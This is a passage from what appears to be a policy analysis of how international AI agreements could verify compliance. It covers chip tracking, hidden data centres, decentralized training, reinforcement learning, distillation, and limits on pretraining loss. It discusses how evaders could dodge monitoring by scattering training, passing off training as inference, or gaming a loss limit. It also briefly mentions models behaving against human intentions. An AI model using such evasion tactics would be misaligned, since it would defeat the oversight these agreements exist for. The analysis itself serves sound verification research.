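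Chips improve more slowly than that. The computation that leading AI chips perform per unit of energy doubles about every two years, according to Rahman's (2024) analysis for Epoch AI, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, after inflation. The improvement comes in spurts. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell.

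Whole sites may lag behind the best chips in energy efficiency. Epoch AI describes today's largest data centres as approaching a gigawatt. If the largest, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, draws about that much, it uses nearly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is half of what an H100 site needs per chip, about four years after the H100 came out. If efficiency had improved by 40 per cent a year, the power needed would have fallen to about a quarter.

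The next table applies three years of both trends to the example. The second row uses slower algorithmic progress, 1.5-fold a year, because small runs may benefit less from new methods than large ones.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | H100-equivalents needed | Power with H100s | Power with newer chips | Price of newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 41 MW | 15 MW | $270 million |
| 1.5 | 8,700 | 12 MW | 4.4 MW | $80 million |
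| 3 | 1,100 | 1.5 MW | 0.55 MW | $10 million |
| 6 | 135 | 0.19 MW | 0.07 MW | $1.3 million |

If only chips improved, the site would still be visible to satellites after three years, and its power use would fall below 10 megawatts only after about four. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, that drop would take one year, and chips would account for about a quarter of the reduction in power, measured on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, chips would account for nearly half.

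With a threefold gain, the site three years from now would look like a hotel or a hospital from above, and its power use would not stand out to a utility. Customs data would not help either, because 1,100 chips are about one six-hundredth of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers have already brought into China. With a sixfold gain, the project would also be far smaller than the ones Baker and colleagues studied. Inspectors would have to rely on informants and records.

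The columns for newer chips assume that a secret project can buy them. If an agreement tracks every new AI chip from the factory onwards, a hidden site can use only chips that its owners diverted earlier. It can still improve its algorithms, but not its hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect chip tracking to remain more effective than searching as the necessary compute falls. A secret factory for leading AI chips isn't feasible for now, because only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates the packaging that joins memory and processor.

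The stock of untracked chips depends heavily on when tracking begins. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the latest year's sales will make up about 60 per cent of all the computing power sold so far. Tracking that starts one year before an agreement takes effect would therefore cover more than half of the computing power sold by then.

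### Overtaking the leaders is harder to hide

While the site needed for a fixed capability shrinks, the largest sites keep growing. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is currently the largest, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than a hundred times the chips in the example. Analysts can forecast Hyperion's size and timing more than a year in advance because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the construction through satellite images and permits.

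A state that tried to match such a site in secret would have the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if the trend held. Even at 0.7 kilowatts each, that is 1.75 gigawatts, or 175 times the size at which satellites become reliable. A verifier who checked the same regions every few months would have several chances to notice construction. The verifier would have to rely more on satellite images than researchers do in America, since a state hiding a project won't publish its permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends the images for future AI agreements because they don't depend on what companies and authorities disclose.

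A challenger may not need a site like that. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the 29,000 H100s in the example could have trained any of those in 100 days. But experiments also take compute, so a challenger would probably need far more than 29,000 chips to find equally good methods by itself. If it could steal or copy the methods, it would need far fewer, and the growth of the leaders' data centres would no longer help the verifier.

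Seeing a giant site doesn't show what it is for, either. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it", because companies keep some of their rental deals secret.

### How large could a hidden project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten derive a rough upper limit from production figures. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about their chips. But a million is more than thirty times the number in the example, so this kind of count cannot rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP.

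The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that proposed Plan A as a deal between the United States and China, estimates how much compute China could hide, according to a comment quoting the group under its forum post *Additional research for Plan A*. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides acted competently, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as much as the largest known data centre holds today.

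A median of 1.5 million fits that interval only if the world has more than 100 million H100-equivalents when the deal starts, about five times today's total. The estimate therefore assumes a deal some years from now. The same percentages of today's roughly 20 million give 20,000 to 280,000. The low end is somewhat below the 29,000 that the project in the example needs. After three years of threefold annual gains, those 20,000 would be eighteen times what the project needs.

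The group's supporters stress that the hidden share is small. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, puts it at 1.5 per cent and reports the group's calculation that a hidden project of that size would need more than ten years to reach a decisive strategic advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview about the plan, write that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent, but this is compatible with the higher figure because Epoch AI has to work from outside, while under Plan A governments would open their records to each other.

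The ten-year estimate depends on the hidden project not getting new algorithms. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a defender of the plan explains that new algorithms spread to secret projects while compute does not, so the monitored projects would grow mainly by adding compute and would limit algorithmic research. The commenter who had quoted the estimate asks what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the methods that others had given up. With more than a million H100-equivalents, it could run many experiments.

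Ten years is also the time to reach a decisive lead, and the project could develop a capability that is dangerous in itself much sooner. It is not an estimate of how long the project would stay hidden. The median of 1.5 million is what China could divert before any allowance for detection, and a project of that size would need about as much power as a large power station produces, even with efficient chips. To stay hidden, it would have to be split across many sites, and each extra site would need more staff and deliveries and add another chance of discovery.

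### Rules that reach below the data centre

Some proposals set limits at sizes too small for any outside method to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten list the computing-speed thresholds in several of them. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would require a licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, which is about 1,000 H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require one above 10^17 FLOP/s, or 100 H100s. The MIRI proposal's limit is 16 H100s, which draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars.

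A limit of this kind can work while the chips in question are specialized products that a handful of factories make and a few thousand customers buy. It becomes harder to enforce as ordinary devices catch up. If performance per dollar kept rising 49 per cent a year, the price of the computing power of sixteen H100s would fall from $500,000 in 2025 to about $70,000 in 2030 and $9,000 in 2035. If energy efficiency kept rising 40 per cent a year, that much computing power would draw less than a kilowatt by 2035, about as much as a powerful gaming computer. Researchers have measured these trends over only a few years, so extending them for ten is uncertain, but even at half the pace the limit would apply to many small firms and some private buyers.

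Rules on using AI models will have to cover ordinary devices sooner than rules on training them, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the performance of the best AI models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year, through open models that anyone can download. A treaty that restricted the use of such a model would have to cover computers in private homes. Consumer hardware is still poorly suited to training. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis, and it remains unclear whether people could use large numbers of them to violate a treaty.

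If everyday electronics could support a secret project, states would have to choose between monitoring them and accepting that they cannot check projects too small to need a data centre. Scher and Thiergart would define certain products as AI chips and exempt the rest, as American export controls already do. Such a list needs regular revision as the exempt products get faster, and each revision brings more owners under the rules. Astral Codex Ten expects agreements between distrustful states to become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. It says that stopping that trend entirely might take measures that look authoritarian or a general slowdown of the economy, and it would prefer that states get what they want from a deal before hardware reaches that point.

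## Can training be spread over many small sites?

Developers can spread training over distant sites, and volunteers have already trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. That run used about a thousandth as much compute as the training of Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025. This matters for verification because a secret project too large for one inconspicuous building could divide its chips among many. It would still need at least as many chips, and more people to look after them.

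### Why the chips normally sit together

In each training step, a model makes predictions about a batch of text, and the training software works out how to adjust each of the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) to reduce the errors. A large run divides each batch among many chips, which have to combine their adjustments before the next step can start. Each exchange involves about one number per parameter.

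Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training a large model would take over home internet connections. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, and its training took about 235,000 steps. Sending and receiving 32 bits for every parameter at 60 megabits per second would take eight days at each step, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

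Distance also causes delays. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, the researcher Ege Erdil explains that every connection along the route adds a fixed delay and that light in a fibre-optic cable travels at only two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Developers therefore put thousands of chips in one building, joined by very fast cables, and satellites can see these buildings.

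### Training with fewer exchanges

Low-communication training lets each group of chips work alone for a long time before it exchanges anything with the others. The best-known method comes from Google DeepMind, where Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described this cycle:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, typically 500.
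3. Each group works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the cycle.
4. The system averages these changes over all groups, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the result back to every group.

If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the cycle, θ_i for those of group i at the end, and k for the number of groups, the average change is:

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_k)]

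The simplest update would be θ − Δ, the average of all the copies. DiLoCo works better with momentum, where each update also moves some distance in the direction of earlier updates.

Eight groups that waited 500 steps between exchanges (H = 500) communicated 500 times less than in conventional training. The resulting model predicted text slightly better than one trained conventionally with the same compute. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 made predictions only 2.9 per cent worse. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, more than a thousand times fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

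DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, so it needs a fast connection for a short time while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes. The groups of chips exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training during the exchange, and round each number they send to four bits. In a simulation with models of up to 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second kept the chips busy 95 per cent of the time, compared with the 100 to 300 gigabits per second that conventional training needed. The required speed fell slightly as models grew, because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the exchange.

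These improvements can be fragile. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to train models with 1.5 billion parameters using only the second change, training during the exchange. Training broke down within about 900 steps, apparently because it also needed the exchange to be split into parts to stay stable.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, lets the groups train at different speeds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) explains that once enough groups have sent in their work, a central program merges it without waiting for the rest, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that breaks down can rejoin later. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits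 per second. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent accuracy in tests, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training.

With this version, Google mixed chips of different generations in one run without losing quality, so a secret project could use whatever chips it could collect. Training also continues when a group drops out, so inspectors who close one site may not stop the run.

### What developers have trained this way

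Covenant-72B is the largest model trained over the internet so far. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. Participants exchanged updates compressed more than 146-fold, and a program scored their contributions to keep out junk.

The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally. The compute figures use the common rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives a score of about 25.

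| Model | Year | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (conventional) | 2023 | 70 billion | 8 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Consilience did no better than chance on this test, so Covenant-72B was a big improvement. It matched a conventional model of similar size, but that model was almost three years old. Lidin and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the models learned from different data. A conventional model trained on the newer data might have beaten both.

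Covenant-72B is still relevant to a strict agreement, because the MIRI proposal would require approval and monitoring for a run of that size.

### How far the method can scale

Epoch AI expects slow connections to be manageable. Developers have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing communication, and INTELLECT-1 used only two basic ones. Erdil was more pessimistic, telling Transformer that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable.

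Spreading a run over more sites does make it less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one group of chips to eight costs as much performance as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same, the penalty for n groups is:

penalty = 1.5^(log n / log 8)

A secret project spread over 10,000 groups would therefore need six times as many chips, or six times as long to train. Better algorithms would make up for this loss in about 20 months if they cut the compute needed threefold a year, and in a year if they cut it sixfold.

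Epoch AI thinks the real limit is collecting enough chips. At the end of 2025, the largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the computing speed of a frontier data centre. The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

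Epoch AI estimated how far internet training could grow by looking at other projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak, enough for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would allow a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that internet training could keep growing quickly for three to six years but is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The Folding@home comparison may be too optimistic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that AI training is a very different kind of work from simulating proteins.

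Epoch AI measures how far decentralized training lags behind the frontier, which keeps advancing, but a treaty's threshold may stay fixed. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP, so growth of twentyfold a year would bring decentralized runs to 10^26 FLOP in less than two years. That pace will be hard to sustain because the growth started from tiny experiments. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would need well over a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, even if spreading the work caused no loss of efficiency.

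### One owner with several large sites

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge.

Large companies already train single models across more than one data centre, mainly because no single place can supply enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join clusters in different regions.

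Sites like these are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a run with 10 gigawatts of power, a hundred times larger than Grok 4's. Ten one-gigawatt sites could supply that power, and each would be a hundred times the size at which satellite images become reliable. The research firm SemiAnalysis has mapped from the outside Google's linked sites in Ohio and in Iowa and Nebraska, including three about 15 miles apart.

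The links between data centres are becoming harder to detect than the buildings themselves. Google's training run across four regions needed only the kind of connection that data centres can already get. This counts against Transformer's argument that a network of small data centres would need so much new fibre-optic cable that the construction would reveal it.

An agreement that counts compute separately at each site would miss a training run spread over several sites. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, in clusters that are individually too small for frontier work. Together, these clusters would have more than four times the capacity of the 29,000 H100s that can perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors therefore have to add up the compute that goes into a model across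 all sites, which requires activity records from each site and a way to compare them.

### Many small sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) warns that developers could scatter their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring rules, and argues that regulations must be designed to detect this.

Unlike a state's secret network, a volunteer network has to advertise to attract participants. Covenant-72B, for example, was coordinated through a public blockchain. Verifiers would know about such a run, but they might not be able to stop it. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network without a central operator could leave governments with nobody to hold responsible and no obvious way to shut it down, though no training network was fully decentralised when they wrote. An agreement could still make each state responsible for participants on its own territory.

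A state that runs a secret training network can be held to the treaty, but it has a strong incentive to hide the network. Folding@home is a poor guide to how large such a network could become, because the state doesn't need volunteers. The network's size depends on how many chips the state can divert and how many people can keep the secret.

### Countermeasures

The original MIRI proposal required registration for clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed, and it counted chips as one cluster if fast links joined them. Low-communication training can use slower links, so small sites training a model together might not count as one cluster. The proposal also banned networks of small sites that worked on one model, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that this ban would be hard to enforce. If a small site were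 discovered, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network.

MIRI has therefore added a memory limit, under which a cluster must also be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every group must hold a complete copy of the model, so the limit restricts the size of model that a small site can help train. MIRI estimates from a simulation that the limit would make a secret frontier-scale run cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. Every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register, because eight B200s exceed both limits.

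The memory limit would not fully solve the problem. Some developers are learning to split the model itself between sites, so no site needs a full copy. The limit's estimated benefit is also extrapolated from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. Rahman rates the limit as moderately effective against both states and other groups, with little burden on everyone else.

Tracking chips addresses the problem more directly, because a scattered project needs at least as many chips as a concentrated one. The MIRI proposal would first locate as many existing chips as possible and then track them. Rahman rates a register with checks on each chip's location as highly effective against non-state groups but only moderately effective against states.

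Investigators can also trace payments, because small sites still have to buy or rent their hardware. Rahman recommends forensic accounting to find disguised purchases. Cloud companies know which customers use a lot of compute, but a customer who divides a run among several of them may look unremarkable to each. Kryś and colleagues say that monitoring the volume and destination of data traffic might reveal such a run, although operators could disguise the pattern and the providers would have to share information. They think work on identity checks for cloud customers is moving too slowly to deal with this risk. Financial checks are weaker when the violator is a government, which can pay from secret budgets and control its own banks' records.

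People are the hardest part of a scattered project to control. MIRI estimates that such a project would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. If each of 100 people had a one in a thousand chance of reporting the project, it would have a 90 per cent chance of staying secret. With 10,000 people, that chance would fall below one in 20,000. This assumes that people decide independently and understand what they have seen. Vetted staff who fear punishment are less likely to talk, and a technician who repairs one rack may not know what it is for. MIRI proposes rewards and legal protection for people who report violations. Rahman notes that measures which force a project to use more sites also make whistleblowers more effective.

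Inspectors could follow up a report with a visit at short notice. Under the MIRI proposal, the United States and China could demand such inspections at random or on suspicion. Evidence found at one site might lead inspectors to the rest of the network.

Restricting fast networking equipment looks less useful than it once did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a warning that the value of such restrictions is "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between sites.

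### Does distribution change much?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of compute, think the fears are exaggerated. They told Transformer that only around a dozen companies have the data centres to train a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any useful method that smaller networks invent. Companies also keep building giant data centres even though power for them is hard to find, which suggests that concentrated training still works better.

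This is a good argument about companies under a government that wants to enforce the rules. It is weaker for an international agreement, because the government itself may be cheating. The other state then can't rely on that country's purchase records or cloud companies.

Compute limits rest on the physical visibility of frontier training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues, however, that this visibility could erode within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also cites Mueller's more sceptical view that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This view goes too far for now, because leading AI chips still come from a few factories and Covenant-72B needed expensive data-centre hardware. It would become more plausible if ordinary devices could do the same work.

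Better experiments would settle part of the disagreement. The sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites is extrapolated from runs with eight groups. Comparing a public run of 10^25 FLOP or more across hundreds of sites with a conventional run on the same data would show whether the penalty stays modest. Friendly governments could test detection by letting one team operate a scattered network while another searched for it.

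A more complete count of the world's chips would resolve more of the uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, which is more than five times the number needed for a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, even with the sixfold penalty.

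## What if capability comes from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or copying another model?

A model can become far more capable after pretraining, and a threshold that counts only pretraining compute misses these gains. The developer can use reinforcement learning, let the model reason longer about each question, or train it on a stronger model's output. These methods all use compute, often in different places from pretraining. From outside, much of that compute looks like ordinary customer use, so inspectors have to find out what chips are doing as well as how many there are.

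*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that American, European, British and Chinese efforts to regulate advanced AI were largely based on the assumption that better models would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning. Pretraining has since sped up again, so limits on it still matter, but they cover only part of what makes a model capable.

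### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5, which had scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers turned to reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models instead. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports long, log-linear improvement from this kind of training, meaning that each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to performance. The gains continue, but each one takes more effort than the last.

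Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. A model with P parameters performs about 2P operations for each token it writes. Learning from a token takes about 6P, because the software also has to work out the adjustments. If the model generates k attempts for every one it learns from, then:

share of operations spent generating = 2k / (2k + 6)

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts takes 25 per cent of the operations if the model learns from every attempt and 57 per cent if it learns from one in four. Its share of chip time is usually higher, because each new token has to wait for the previous one, which leaves the chips partly idle. A treaty therefore has to state whether the operations used to generate attempts count towards a threshold. If only the learning counts, a developer whose model learns from one attempt in four can truthfully declare only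 43 per cent of the operations.

Reinforcement learning can also start long after pretraining, and a developer can apply it to the same pretrained model more than once. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's published data that two of its models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, came from the same pretraining run. If so, a monitor who waited for another large pretraining run would not have expected the second model.

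In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts don't have to be next to the ones that adjust the model. The generating machines need a fresh copy of the model from time to time, and they send back text and scores. A monitor would see busy chips that exchange less data than in pretraining and perhaps serve unusually few customers.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better on hard problems if it can write more steps. These steps take compute each time someone uses the model. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, for example, uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so a token takes about 7 × 10^10 FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 7 × 10^13 FLOP, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much. That equals only about a minute of one H100's computing power at a tenth of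 its top speed.

The total becomes large when many copies work at once. A million such answers a day would occupy about 800 H100s and use 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, more than the MIRI proposal would allow for training, although no training takes place. A rule that counted inference in the same way would also cover popular chatbots.

A government could move chips from serving customers to a secret project within hours, without any new building or delivery that satellites could detect. Inspectors who had tested the model only with short reasoning would also have underestimated what it could do with longer reasoning. To limit this use of chips, an agreement would have to restrict how many chips run models or check what those chips are used for.

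It is hard to tell how much of recent progress came from longer reasoning and how much from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared, but developers increased both inference compute and reinforcement learning in the same few months. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which came from a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions. If so, reinforcement learning improves the skills developers train for much more than other skills, and a verifier who tests the others could miss the improvement.

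### Copying another model

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers, often with their reasoning, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already spent the compute needed to discover how to solve the problems. Suppose a model the size of MAI-Thinking-1 generates 10 billion tokens and a model with 7 billion parameters is trained on them. Generation takes 7 × 10^20 FLOP and training takes 4.2 × 10^20. The total is about a ninth of the 10^22 FLOP threshold below which the MIRI proposal does not restrict training.

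The copy is usually weaker than the original, especially on tasks that its training examples don't cover. Its developer also needs a pretrained model to start from, but can download one.

Training a model to copy a stronger one is too short and too small to stand out in satellite images or electricity records. If the stronger model is available only as an online service, its owner has a better chance of noticing the copying, because it can see which accounts ask an unusual number of questions or request long explanations. A verifier would therefore depend on records from a company that has done nothing wrong and may be in the other country. If anyone can download the stronger model, those records don't exist. An agreement could count the original's training compute towards the copy, but inspectors would first have to find out which model the developer had copied.

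### Can inspectors tell training from inference?

Many proposed agreements, including MIRI's, would permit inference and restrict training. If an operator could pass off training as inference, all the chips in legal use would be available for prohibited training.

Conventional pretraining is fairly recognisable when nobody disguises it. All the chips compute at the same time and then exchange their adjustments to the model, so power use rises and falls across the whole site and the network carries heavy traffic. A chatbot service runs many separate copies of a model that exchange little data, and its load changes with the time of day.

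Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because generating attempts produces the same kind of load. Inspectors could look for the periodic model updates sent to the generating machines, but a company that often improves its public model sends such updates too. Low-communication training also removes some of the network traffic that would identify pretraining. And when customers leave AI agents working overnight, a service's load varies less over the day, which makes it look more like training.

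Baker and colleagues would start from what the operator declares and check whether the measurements agree with it. This is easier than identifying an unknown computation, but in 2025 they still listed unsolved problems for every kind of data:

| Data | What it could show | What engineers still had to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Power and similar sensors | Whether declared work adds up to the site's total | Predicting a workload's best achievable efficiency and its power use |
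| Taps on the network between chips | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Proving that a cluster ran only that work |
| Logs made by the chips | Which code ran, and on which model and data | Reading code that someone has deliberately obscured, and securing the chip itself |

The efficiency problem matters a great deal on large sites. If inspectors assume that chips achieve 30 per cent of their top speed and the operator secretly reaches 45 per cent, the inspectors miss a third of the computation. On a site with 100,000 H100s, that third equals the output of about 33,000 chips, which is more than enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

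Baker and colleagues expect chip logs to eventually give the smallest margin of error, but today's chips may be too insecure and need replacing. Sensors and some kinds of network tap could be added to existing machines. Checking the data they collect would probably also require a trusted data centre of the kind Scher and Thiergart describe. Chips that can only do inference would avoid part of the problem.

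### A limit on pretraining loss

Compute thresholds weaken as methods improve, so an agreement could instead limit what pretraining achieves. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques use intelligence gained by learning to predict a very large body of data. He therefore considers prediction the best thing to track.

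OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of p_1 the first time, p_2 the second time and so on, the log-perplexity is:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)

A perfect predictor would score 0. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent, and 0.76 means 47 per cent.

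Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current ways of checking models to work less well by then. Developers would therefore agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

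A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, the model still counts as equally advanced. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, measured as log-perplexity. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which would give states little time to negotiate a limit and set up inspections.

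The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape comes from how it was measured, and that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text. The figures may also not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, and OpenAI's 2026 models were also better at many other things.

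### What loss leaves out

The same figures show that a limit on pretraining loss would have missed almost all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed over that period, except with GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Nearly all of the progress came from reasoning and from training after pretraining.

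Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with its own loss data and a comparison of OpenAI's models. The losses in the table appear in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the reply. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (log-perplexity) | Capability score |
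|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is large. On the public version of the index, whose scores are only roughly comparable, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, released more than three years later, at 162. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, the more capable model.

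Developers could also deliberately make their loss look worse to stay within a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports Kaplan's view that changes to training could raise the measured loss while barely reducing the model's ability. Inspectors would then have to look for scores that are too bad, whereas researchers normally worry about scores that are too good because the model has seen the test text before. Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection as Kaplan in the discussion under Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game, but agrees that sabotaging the score on a known text is trivial.

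Kaplan also objects that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments in which its models practise tasks, and he says there is evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica points out that companies could also use a pause in pretraining to find better methods, then advance quickly when the pause ended. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute, because limiting each model's capability lets knowledge of better methods build up.

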